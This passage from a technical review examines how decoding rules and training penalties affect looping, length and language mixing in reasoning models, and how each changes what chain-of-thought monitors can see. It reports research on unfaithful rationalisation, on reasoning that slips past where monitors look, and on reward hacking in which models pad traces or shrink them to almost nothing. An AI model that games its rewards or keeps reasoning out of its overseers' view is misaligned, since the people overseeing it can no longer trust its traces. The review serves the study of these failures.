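The newer advice varies. Qwen kept the penalty at 1.5 for Qwen3.5-9B but dropped it to zero for Qwen3.6-27B, at least for general tasks in thinking mode. On the page of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that two sections gave different settings, one of which recommended 1.5 for reasoning tasks with thinking turned off.

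A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Developers now recommend it, which suggests that they trust the newer models' low-probability tokens more than they trusted R1's, but this doesn't prove that the models have stopped looping. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user reported endless repetition with every setting, including the recommended one. A temperature of 0.4 with a repetition penalty of 1.1 seemed stable until the context reached about 30,000 tokens. The model would finish a large file, reject the result and start over, or call the same tool with the same inputs dozens of times. This is only one person's experience, but it shows a kind of loop that penalties on single tokens are poorly suited to stop.

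### Do these settings make the reasoning less honest?

Decoding settings don't train the model, so they give it no incentive to hide anything, but they can still make a trace less informative.

A loop is a fair sign that a problem is too hard for the model. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard AIME problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones. A higher temperature removes most of the loops, but the problems remain hard for the model. On the star graph with no exploration, the greedy model bounced back and forth. With sampling, its walks looked much more purposeful, but they reached the goal no more often than guessing would. To keep this warning sign, an operator can run the same prompt once with greedy decoding and record whether the response loops. Unusually long responses are another hint that the model is struggling.

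Repetition penalties can also make the decoder pick words that the model ranked second or third. The replacement is usually a harmless synonym, but a monitor may rely on particular words, and a penalty for repeating "test" could lead the model to use a vaguer term for the same thing. This shift would come from the decoder, but it could look like the vocabulary drift that training produces.

The direct evidence on faithfulness concerns temperature. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asks models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, must be rationalising at least once. GPT-4o-mini's rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.1% at a temperature of 0.3 and 13.7% at 0.7, a difference well within the margin of error. At 1.0, the unfaithful pairs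 came from the same types of question (the correlation with the results at 0.7 was 0.992). The bias evidently comes from the model's weights, not the temperature, and changing the temperature doesn't remove it. However, GPT-4o-mini isn't a reasoning model, and its chains of thought are shorter than those that loop.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studies reasoning that continues after the model's answer is fixed. The main experiments used greedy decoding, so the researchers repeated two of them at a temperature of 0.6, with 60 problems in each and three responses per problem. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 20% more text on mathematics problems and was slightly less accurate. A 7B model distilled from R1 gave the same answer all three times on 93% of logic problems, which the researchers interpreted as evidence that its answer was still fixed early.

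That inference is weak. The 7B model was right 97.2% of the time, so three independent responses would all be right on about 92% of the problems (0.972³) even if the model had needed every word of its reasoning. Llama's extra text is somewhat better evidence, since it didn't improve accuracy. Neither experiment varied a repetition penalty, so we can't tell from them whether pushing a model away from the words it would otherwise use makes its reasoning less faithful.

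## What do budget forcing, forced stopping and forced language change?

Temperature and penalties change the probability of each token. An operator can also intervene directly by ending the model's reasoning, forcing it to continue, or blocking certain words. These rules work well for changing the visible text, but their effect on the answer is much harder to predict.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model, then controlled how long the new model, s1-32B, reasoned. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it finishes thinking. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted this marker at a chosen limit, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model went on to answer. To lengthen it, they stopped the model from writing the marker and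 usually added "Wait".

In the paper's example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. The program adds "Wait", and the model rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

With this method, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 56.7%. The contest has 30 problems, so the gain is two problems. The researchers also compared what to add after blocking the marker, blocking it twice each time:

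| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| (marker not blocked) | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Blocking the marker without adding anything made the model worse on two of the three tests. "Wait" did best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem.

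The gains flattened at six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops. This fits the account of Pipis and colleagues, since a model that has no useful step left can still restate an old one. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest adding a frequency penalty or raising the temperature to prevent this. The frequency penalty seems a poor choice because it did badly in tests by Ginart and colleagues.

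Later work found little benefit from adding "Wait". In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Models went back and forth between answers on some problems and repeated their previous answer on most. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that when a model from the R1 family was forced to continue up to 20 times, its traces got longer and its accuracy fell. In one case, the model had found the correct answer well within its budget, but after a forced restart it reopened settled steps and reached a wrong answer.

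In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a version of Qwen3.5-4B they had trained by RL with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt. They removed its final answer, added "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. With 64,000 tokens available, the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per response but gained little accuracy: none on AIME, 2.7 points on GPQA, and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

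### What a forced stop rescues

Ending the reasoning at a limit is more reliable. A response that loops until it runs out of tokens scores zero because it contains no answer, while a forced stop at least makes the model give its best guess. With a limit of around 30,000 thinking tokens, s1-32B's score rose from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH500 and from 56.6% to 57.6% on GPQA, two more correct answers on each. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the gain to looping responses that were made to answer.

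The effect is much larger when the limit is tight. Zavidnyi and colleagues gave the original Qwen3.5-4B only 4,000 tokens, which was rarely enough for it to finish:

| Benchmark | Responses cut off at 4,000 tokens | Gain in accuracy from forcing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 100% | 8.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.8% | 56.2 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 97.1% | 14.5 points |

Part of this gain comes from leaving room for an answer. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared a total limit of 512 tokens with a rule that stops the thinking after 512 tokens and then allows 1,500 more. The second setting cut truncation and produced more readable answers in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task. But it both forced a stop and added room, so the study can't separate their effects.

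A forced stop can't supply reasoning that the model hasn't done yet. On *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models with different information must work out how to communicate, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 59.7% of episodes with unlimited thinking, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 20.4% without thinking. The capped model ran out of time less often than the model without thinking, but it took more wrong actions (109 versus 97, in 216 episodes).

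### Thinking budgets in current models

Many programs that run open models now include this kind of limit. vLLM, which is widely used, counts tokens from the start of the reasoning and forces the end marker when the count reaches the operator's budget. The operator can add a phrase before the marker to make the ending more natural, and vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* gives the example "I have to give the solution based on the reasoning directly now." NVIDIA's version allows an extra 10% of the budget by default so that the model can finish its sentence, according to NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*.

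Companies that host their own models are moving from token counts to effort levels. A settings table from the software company Docker lists token budgets for Gemini 2.5, but levels from minimal to high for Gemini 3 and a similar scale for OpenAI's models. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error if a request sets a fixed thinking budget. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* describes the replacement, in which the model decides whether to think, and how much, based on how complex the request is. An effort level influences how much the model writes but doesn't cut it off at a set number of tokens, so it offers less protection against a runaway loop.

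### Stopping when the answer settles

A fixed budget gives easy and hard problems the same limit. Early-exit rules try to stop each trace when further reasoning no longer helps.

The most direct rule forces an answer at regular intervals and stops when successive answers agree. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a way to force answers without disturbing the reasoning. The procedure pauses a run every 8,192 tokens, forces an answer from a copy of the text so far, stores it, and lets the original run continue. Other rules use the model's probabilities. *SyncThink* (2026) tracks the score of the end-of-thinking marker and stops when that score suggests the model is ready to answer. *EntroCut* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

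Supporters of early exit argue that long reasoning can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *SyncThink* gives a GPQA example in which the model was ready to choose the right option, A, then wrote "Wait, but I need to relate this to..." and eventually chose C.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found that, across several models and benchmarks, between about 2% and 4% of chains of thought would have given a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one. A stopping rule that rescued all of them would therefore add only 2 to 4 points of accuracy. In two comparisons, stopping when answers agreed used a little over half as many tokens as the full budget, but accuracy fell from about 77% to 65.5% in one and 61.3% in the other. A model can evidently give the same wrong answer several times before it finds the right one.

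The same paper explains why long reasoning can look more harmful than it is. Accuracy among the chains still running fell as the budget grew from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, because the chains that finished and left the group were disproportionately correct. Their departure lowered accuracy by 16.8 points for a 1.5B model and 24.4 points for a 7B model, while the chains that kept going improved by 8.5 and 20.0 points.

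*The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a model with a 512-token limit was right 99.0% of the time when its reasoning ended naturally and 31.8% when the limit cut it off. Truncation must account for some of the gap, but there is a similar selection effect here, because harder problems need longer reasoning and so are more likely to be cut off.

### Predicting a loop before it starts

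*Circular Reasoning* presents a detector for the stage just before a verbatim loop, when the model is already repeating itself in different words. The model's internal activations change at this stage, and a simple linear classifier can detect the change.

For each sentence *i*, the program averages the activations in the model's last layer, and the classifier turns the average into a score *xᵢ*. A high score means that the model's state resembles one inside a loop. Since a single sentence can score high by accident, the program adds up the evidence using the cumulative sum (CUSUM) algorithm:

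$$S_i = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{i-1} + (x_i - r)\bigr)$$

Here *r* is the average score in traces that don't loop. If ten sentences in a row each score 0.5 above *r*, the total rises from 0 to 5. If one sentence scores 3 above *r* and the next few score below *r*, the total soon falls back towards 0. The program raises an alarm only when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. The researchers set the threshold for each model using 50 traces without loops.

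They tested eight models on LoopBench under greedy decoding, with at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces for each. The detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the repetition began and raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal traces. On average, the alarm came about 45 sentences early (roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens). When the total didn't have to stay high for several sentences, the detector caught more loops but raised false alarms on 40% to 62% of normal traces.

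These error rates matter more in ordinary use, where loops are rarer than in the test. The detector for the 7B R1-distilled Qwen caught 74% of loops and had a false-alarm rate of 24%. If 5% of 1,000 traces loop, it would catch 37 of the 50 loops but also flag 228 of the 950 normal traces, so about six in seven alarms would be false. Stopping the model at every alarm would interrupt a lot of good reasoning. A less disruptive response would be to force an answer from a copy of the trace and let the original continue.

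The detector ignores loops of digits because long calculations may require repetition. The experiments measured only how well it predicts loops, not whether intervening when it raises an alarm leads to more correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that their method mitigates loops at decoding time without removing their cause, which they think would require a change in training.

### Banning and discouraging words

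Words such as "Wait" and "But" tend to precede a statement loop, so an operator may want to suppress them. The program can ban a word by setting the probability of its tokens to zero, or discourage it by subtracting a fixed amount from their logits. For example, if the model gives "Alternatively" a probability of 40% at the start of a sentence, subtracting 3 from its logit divides its odds by about 20 and lowers its probability to about 3%. The program could apply this penalty only during the first few hundred tokens of each approach, so that the model doesn't abandon an idea too soon.

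*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 of these words per response in 6,023 responses, and 37% of them were "wait". The paper concludes that models don't need such words to reason effectively and often reason more efficiently without them. This agrees with the finding above that suppressing unnecessary checks cut token use by about a fifth.

But a ban can also prevent useful corrections. In the raspberry example, "Wait" led the model to find its own mistake. OpenThinker also needed to change its approach to the problem about numbers divisible by 22, because its first equation was wrong.

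Frequent switching may also be a symptom of being on the wrong track, not the cause. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled responses from s1-32B until the reasoning was shorter than a set limit, and found that tighter limits gave better accuracy. On one problem, the short response took the right approach immediately, while the longer one backtracked a lot. They suspect that short traces are mostly those where the model was on the right track from the start. If so, forbidding the model to switch would make its bad traces look more like its good ones without correcting the approach.

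### Forcing the reasoning into one language

An operator can ask the model to reason in a particular language, write the opening of its reasoning in that language, or block every token from other languages. Li et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested blocking, the strictest method, on QwQ-32B-Preview. The model mixed English into 77.4% of its responses to MATH500 problems in Chinese, with about seven switches per problem. When the researchers allowed only Chinese text, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points (*p* = 0.0017).

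Some of the language switches are clearly useful. The English word "undefined" is one token, while its two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. One can also mean "meaningless", and the other may suggest that something has no definition yet. The model also tended to write "wait a minute" and "Final Answer" in English, so blocking English removes its usual cues for checking and finishing. The measured loss may therefore come partly from these missing cues, not only from losing the advantages of a second language.

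On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam, the model instead did better when it could write only in Chinese. It had probably seen most problems of this kind in Chinese, but still tended to switch to English. Li and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help, and using it to guide decoding raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points. A blanket ban on mixing languages therefore removes useful switches along with harmful ones.

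*Building Multilingual Bridges* tested the two gentler methods on Qwen3.5-4B. Simply asking the model to think in the language of the prompt had little effect. Starting its reasoning with a translation of "Here's a thinking process to solve the problem:" worked much better, but often cost accuracy. The results on four of the six benchmarks, averaged over languages other than English, were:

| Benchmark | Reasoning in the prompt's language: normal / asked / forced opening | Score: normal / forced opening |
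|---|---|---|
| PolyMath (mathematics) | 0.2% / 0.2% / 87.6% | 39.8 / 27.6 |
| MIST-OEG (open-ended writing) | 15.2% / 29.4% / 93.3% | 79.9 / 67.7 |
| Marco-Bench-MIF (following instructions) | 31.4% / 33.3% / 82.3% | 23.8 / 33.8 |
| GlobalPIQA (physical common sense) | 7.9% / 12.2% / 94.7% | 78.6 / 77.0 |

The change of language may not have caused all of the loss. On English prompts, the model already reasoned in English, so the forced opening changed only the first few words, but its score on open-ended writing still fell from 90.8 to 57.3. An opening about solving a problem may be a bad way to start a creative task. On PolyMath, the English score barely changed (24.6 to 23.7), so the language is a more likely cause of the 12-point loss there.

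With the forced opening, Qwen3.5-4B also wrote very long, repetitive traces. The share of 4-grams (runs of four tokens) that repeated earlier ones was above 0.6 on Marco-Bench-MIF and above 0.4 on MIST-OEG, and when the researchers read the traces, they found many stuck in loops. Forced language is therefore a risky fix for a small model that already tends to loop. However, the researchers mainly compared Qwen3.5-4B with other models, so the results don't show how much of the repetition the opening caused. The forced opening raised the score on Marco-Bench-MIF by 10 points, even though repetition was worst there.

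### Does a forced answer follow from the reasoning?

When a program cuts a trace short and forces an answer, the reader may assume that the unfinished reasoning led to that answer. The model may instead have guessed, and a lucky guess looks the same on the page as an answer that the reasoning supports. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Forcing answers from Qwen3.5-4B added 56.2 points on GPQA, so the model was clearly doing better than guessing, but some of its correct answers were probably lucky.

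In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) changed the conclusion at the end of finished traces from six open models and checked whether each model's answer changed to match. They also compared the answers the models gave when they could explain themselves first with those they gave when they had to answer immediately. The models' answers often didn't match the trace's conclusion, and the models often reasoned further in the answer. Ignoring a bad conclusion can improve accuracy, but it makes the trace a worse guide to what the model will do.

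A trace that stops halfway may have no conclusion to compare with the answer. The operator can still force an answer from an empty trace, and do so several times if the model is sampling. If the answers are the same with and without the reasoning, the visible text is little evidence of how the model reached them.

Agreement between answers forced at different points shows only that the answer was already recoverable. *Drop the Act* (2026) treats this as a matter of timing, separate from whether the written steps logically imply the answer and whether they caused the model's internal computation.

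### Reasoning that moves into the answer

After a forced stop, a model may continue reasoning in its answer. *EntroCut* deliberately allows this, because models digress less in their answers and the extra reasoning can make up for a stop that came too early.

The best measurements come from models with thinking mode off from the start. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to check whether the text before the final answer contained an inference step, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote one in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time across five models and lowered average accuracy by about 15 points, so the visible steps were often useful.

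Lei and colleagues did not test stops in the middle of a trace, but a model could easily continue reasoning after the end-of-reasoning marker there too. That reasoning is still visible, so this isn't necessarily dishonest, but a monitor that reads only the part labelled as reasoning would miss it. An operator who counts only the tokens before the marker could also overestimate how well a budget works.

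### Words the model didn't write

Budget forcing puts words in the trace that look like the model's own. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning* inserts a sentence that starts "I have run out of thinking budget" and announces the final answer. A monitor might take this sentence as evidence that the model was aware of its budget, even though a program wrote it. Likewise, an inserted "Wait" looks like doubt, and a ban on "Wait" can make a trace look more confident than the model's probabilities justify.

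Inserted words can also change the model's behaviour. Qwen3's standard stop phrase, for example, mentions limited time. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which studies how reasoning affects a model's reading of words such as "some" and "or", therefore adds a second condition that inserts only the closing marker, to separate the effect of less thinking from the effect of apparent time pressure.

Xiong and colleagues measured how inserted steps affect the rest of a trace. In one test, they added a false step that relabelled the options of a multiple-choice question. A consistent model would either point out the mistake and keep its conclusion, or change its conclusion to match the new labels. On GPQA, QwQ responded consistently in one of these ways in 40% of cases when the step read like ordinary reasoning, and in 69% when it read like a correction of earlier work. This suggests that wording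 an insertion as a second thought, as "Wait" does, can give it more influence.

Forcing the model to write in Chinese can also make the trace less exact, though easier for a Chinese reader to read. If the program blocks "undefined", for example, the model may write a Chinese word that can mean either "undefined" or "meaningless".

### What operators should log

A monitor can allow for all this only if it knows what the program did. For each response, the operator should record:

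- whether the reasoning ended naturally, and if not, the rule that stopped it and the token where the stop fell;
- the exact text that the program inserted and its position, including any opening phrase;
- each time the program blocked the end marker;
- the words or languages that it banned or discouraged, and by how much;
- the full answer, along with any answers forced from copies.

According to its configuration reference, vLLM already distinguishes the string it forces at the end of a budget from the tokens that mark a natural end. The forced string can begin with an ordinary sentence, so the log should label that sentence separately from the model's text.

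It is also worth recording whether a limit took effect. In *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, a user describes running Qwen3.5-9B on images of documents. On some dense pages, the model fell into long reasoning loops that used up all its tokens. The user had tried to set a thinking budget, but vLLM ignored it without an error.

A log also helps keep forced traces out of later training data. Zavidnyi and colleagues cut long traces from Qwen3.5-4B at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer and kept the traces with correct answers. Fine-tuning the model on these traces lowered its accuracy on AIME with a 64,000-token budget from 78.8% to 40.4%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct traces that had ended naturally within about the same length raised accuracy to 83.0%. Both sets were short and had correct answers, so filtering by length and correctness would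 not have separated them.

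## What happens when training penalises repetition, length or mixed languages?

Unlike a decoding rule, a penalty during training can stop the finished model from starting a loop. The simplest penalties score only how much the reasoning repeats, how long it is, or which language it is in. They often remove the fault they target, but several of them have produced a new one. Penalties on what the reasoning says carry other risks, which the next section covers.

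### Unlikelihood training

Researchers penalised repetition when training ordinary language models before reasoning models existed. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had a 16-layer Transformer continue passages of text using greedy decoding. In its continuations, 43% of the n-grams (runs of *n* tokens) were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They argued that sampling methods don't solve the underlying problem, because the model's probabilities are still wrong.

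Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of a set *C* of unwanted tokens:

$$\ell = -\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

In the token-level version, *C* contains every earlier token in the passage except the correct next one. With α = 1, a token in *C* adds 0.69 to the loss if its probability is 50% and 4.6 if its probability is 99%, so the loss is largest where the model is very likely to repeat itself.

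The token-level loss is applied to human text, which contains few loops, so training rarely covers the loops that the model itself writes. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation, and the loss lowers the probability of each token in a repeated n-gram. The token-level loss cut repeated runs of four tokens by 36%, and training that included the sequence-level loss cut them by 97%.

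Lowering one token's probability has to raise others. In unlikelihood training with a penalty weight of α = 1, once an unwanted token's probability exceeds 50%, each token-level update raises the probability of all the other tokens, whether or not they make sense. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the method for this and for not reliably lowering every repeated token when there are several. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) combined the method with reinforcement learning. For reasoning models, the penalty is usually part of the RL reward.

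### How a penalty enters the reward

DeepSeek trained R1 with an RL algorithm called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program compares their rewards. If attempt *i* earns a reward of *rᵢ*, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes all the tokens of that attempt more probable, and a negative one makes them all less probable. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the developer subtracts 0.2 from any attempt that loops:

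| Four attempts at one problem | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong, no loops | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| The same, but one right attempt loops before it recovers | 1, 0.8, 0, 0 | +1.21, +0.77, −0.99, −0.99 |
| All wrong, and two of them loop | 0, 0, −0.2, −0.2 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

When the looping attempt is right, training still reinforces it, including the loop, but less strongly than the clean one. When every attempt is wrong, the penalty alone determines what the model learns, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty's effect as large as that of the difference between right and wrong answers. On problems the model can't solve, training therefore changes only the form of its wrong attempts.

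A single score for the whole trace punishes the useful steps along with the loop. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead penalised the repeated tokens. Their program records the n-grams in a trace as it reads, and when one appears again, it gives every token in that n-gram a negative reward.

They used PPO, an RL algorithm in which each token gets credit or blame for the rewards that come after it. A discount factor γ determines how quickly this fades, since a reward *l* tokens later counts for only γ^*l* of its value:

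| γ | 10 tokens later | 100 tokens later | 1,000 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |

With γ at 1, a loop at token 5,000 counts in full against the opening steps of the solution. With γ at 0.99, nearly all the blame falls on the loop and the few hundred tokens before it. The reward for a correct answer needs a high γ, because a good early step may pay off thousands of tokens later. Yeo and colleagues therefore gave each reward its own discount factor and tested several combinations on Llama-3.1-8B:

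| γ for correct answers | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before RL) | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

A fairly local repetition penalty (0.999) did best on three of the four tests. When the reward for correct answers was as local as the most local penalty, the model gave up on each approach too quickly and did worse than it had before RL.

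### Length rewards that teach padding

Yeo and colleagues needed the repetition penalty because of another part of their reward. At first they had rewarded only correct answers. The model's reasoning grew until it overran the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. They then made the reward depend on the length *L*:

$$r(L) = r_{\max} + \frac{r_0 - r_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

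Here *r*₀ is the reward for an extremely short response and *r*ₘₐₓ the reward for one just under the limit *L*ₘₐₓ. In one setting, the reward for a right answer fell from 6 to 5 as the response got longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A trace that hit the limit got a separate penalty. These rewards were meant to make the model brief when it could solve a problem and keep it trying when it couldn't.

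This stabilised both length and accuracy. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. With the settings above, a wrong answer at a quarter of the length limit receives a reward of −8.5, and one at three-quarters receives −1.5, so the model could gain seven points by making a wrong answer longer without getting closer to a solution. The word "alternatively" became rarer over the same period, which suggests that the extra text contained fewer new approaches.

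Adding the n-gram penalty gave shorter traces and better scores on the test sets. But when the model got fewer training problems right, the length reward favoured long traces more strongly, and the researchers needed a stronger repetition penalty to counter it.

Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*, report a more extreme case. Their method, AdaThink-Med, rewards short responses when the model gets an easy medical question right, and long ones when it gets a hard question wrong. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without an n-gram penalty:

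| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RL without a length reward | 56.7% | 410 |
| Length reward, no repetition penalty | 13.3% | 1,024 |
| Length reward and repetition penalty | 55.6% | 64 |

Without the penalty, the length reward made the model repeat itself until it reached its token limit, and it produced no valid reasoning. Adding the penalty raised the score by 42 points over that failed run, but plain RL scored slightly higher than either.

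The length reward may have especially encouraged loops, because it multiplies the length by a factor that rises from 0.5 to 1 as the model's confidence in its text increases. Pipis and colleagues found that confidence rises as a loop continues. Qwen2.5-7B, trained in the same way, needed no repetition penalty, so the risk of looping also depends on what a model tends to write before RL begins.

### What a shorter trace leaves out

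Rewards for brevity can make responses too short and less accurate. Rui and colleagues also tried the length penalty from Kimi 1.5 and ShortBetter, which both favour short responses without compensating for lost accuracy. With both methods, length and accuracy collapsed during training and didn't recover. The researchers suspected that the models were just picking one of the listed options, but the collapse happened again after they removed the options.

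Even when a brevity reward works, accuracy can understate the damage. The researchers had models write diagnoses and treatment plans for 796 real stroke cases, and three clinicians scored the results without knowing which model had written them. "Soundness" here covers how logical and complete the reasoning was:

| Training | Diagnosis: accuracy / soundness | Treatment: accuracy / soundness |
|---|---|---|
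| Plain RL | 81.7 / 76.3 | 74.5 / 72.9 |
| Kimi 1.5's length penalty | 78.3 / 71.3 | 70.5 / 64.2 |
| ShortBetter | 77.2 / 69.4 | 68.7 / 61.5 |
| AdaThink-Med | 83.2 / 78.5 | 77.8 / 74.2 |

For treatment plans, the two simple brevity rewards lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points and soundness by 9 to 11. AdaThink-Med avoided this, probably because it rewards brevity only when the model answers correctly and the question looks easy.

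That protection depends on the threshold for counting a question as easy. When Rui and colleagues moved it so that about 90% of questions qualified, their Qwen model's average response shrank from 106 tokens to 10, hardly more than the answer itself. Accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 53.4%, and this version scored higher than the one they chose on the paper's measure of efficiency, which combines accuracy with brevity. They call the result a length reward hack. It is worse for a monitor than a padded trace, because there is almost nothing to read.

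### Reasoning that copies its prompt

Models that work with long documents often pad their reasoning with text from the prompt. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems hidden in irrelevant text, and measured what share of the three-token sequences in each trace also appeared in the prompt. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, the share rose from 41.5% with 8,000 tokens of context to 70.8% with 64,000. Claude Opus 4.5 copied least, but its share also rose, from 20.0% to 29.7%. When asked for the three most frequent words in a long list of made-up words, a model copied out the list until it had used all of its 16,384 tokens.

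Copying can be useful if the model copies the right passages. Correct traces tended to contain more of the relevant text and less of the rest. The researchers built this distinction into a reward they call GEAR:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,O_{\text{key}} - 0.3\,O_{\text{dist}}$$

*R*ₐcc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *O*ₖₑy is the share of three-token runs in the reasoning that also occur in the relevant passages, and *O*dist is the share that also occur in the distracting ones. A correct trace with an *O*ₖₑy of 20% and an *O*dist of 50% earns 1 + 0.02 − 0.15 = 0.87, while one with 30% and 10% earns 1.00. The difference is small compared with the reward for a right answer, but it means that correct traces can earn different rewards.

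They trained Qwen3.5-9B with different parts of this reward and tested it on four benchmarks that were not in the training data, with up to 32,000 tokens of context:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 68.7 |
| Accuracy only | 78.5 |
| Accuracy, plus the reward for relevant text | 73.4 |
| Accuracy, plus the penalty for distracting text | 72.0 |
| All three | 81.3 |

The penalty alone lowered the score by 6.5 points compared with accuracy-only training. The researchers attribute this to the penalty discouraging all copying, including copying the model needed. Used alone, the reward for relevant text also backfired, because a model that copies everything copies the relevant parts too. In a larger Qwen model, that reward doubled the length of the reasoning on one benchmark, from 2,808 tokens to 5,727. The full reward cut it to 2,066.

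GEAR is the best evidence that rewarding the form of reasoning can repair a fault, since the model became more accurate with less text on new tasks. With 128,000 tokens of context, four times as long as anything in training, its lead over a model trained only for accuracy grew to 4.6 points. But GEAR does more than penalise form, because someone has to mark which passages matter and the reward then teaches the model to look at them.

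The reward for relevant text leaves a gap for oversight because it encourages the model to quote the evidence whether or not the answer depends on that evidence. A trace could cite all the right passages and still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer. Fang and colleagues didn't test for this.

### Keeping to one language

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rewards only for correct answers and the required format, mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

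$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

The language reward is added directly to the total reward. Leaving aside the format reward, a right answer with 90% of its reasoning in the target language scores 1.9, and a wrong answer with 100% scores 1.0. Correctness still matters most, and the language reward mainly separates attempts that are equally correct.

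In DeepSeek's comparison, language consistency declined during training without a reward for it and held steady with one. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the result easier to read. QwQ-32B-Preview lost 5.6 points on mathematics when Li and colleagues blocked English during decoding. The models differ, but a smaller loss from training makes sense because the model has time to learn to do in one language what it used to do in two.

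The scores DeepSeek published for each stage of R1's training don't isolate how much the language reward hurts performance. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. The next version, fine-tuned on a small set of readable traces, scored 59.0%, and RL with the language reward then raised that to 74.0%. The drop to 59.0% came before the language reward was added, and DeepSeek attributes it to the small size of the fine-tuning set.

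*Think Natively* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason and answer in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the language reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English.

The formula counts words regardless of meaning, so o3's strings of "disclaim" and "illusions" would get a full score for English. A model could also raise its score by padding. If 10 of its 100 words are foreign, adding 100 words of English filler raises the share of English from 90% to 95%. The language reward therefore fixes language mixing but not gibberish, drifted vocabulary or padding.

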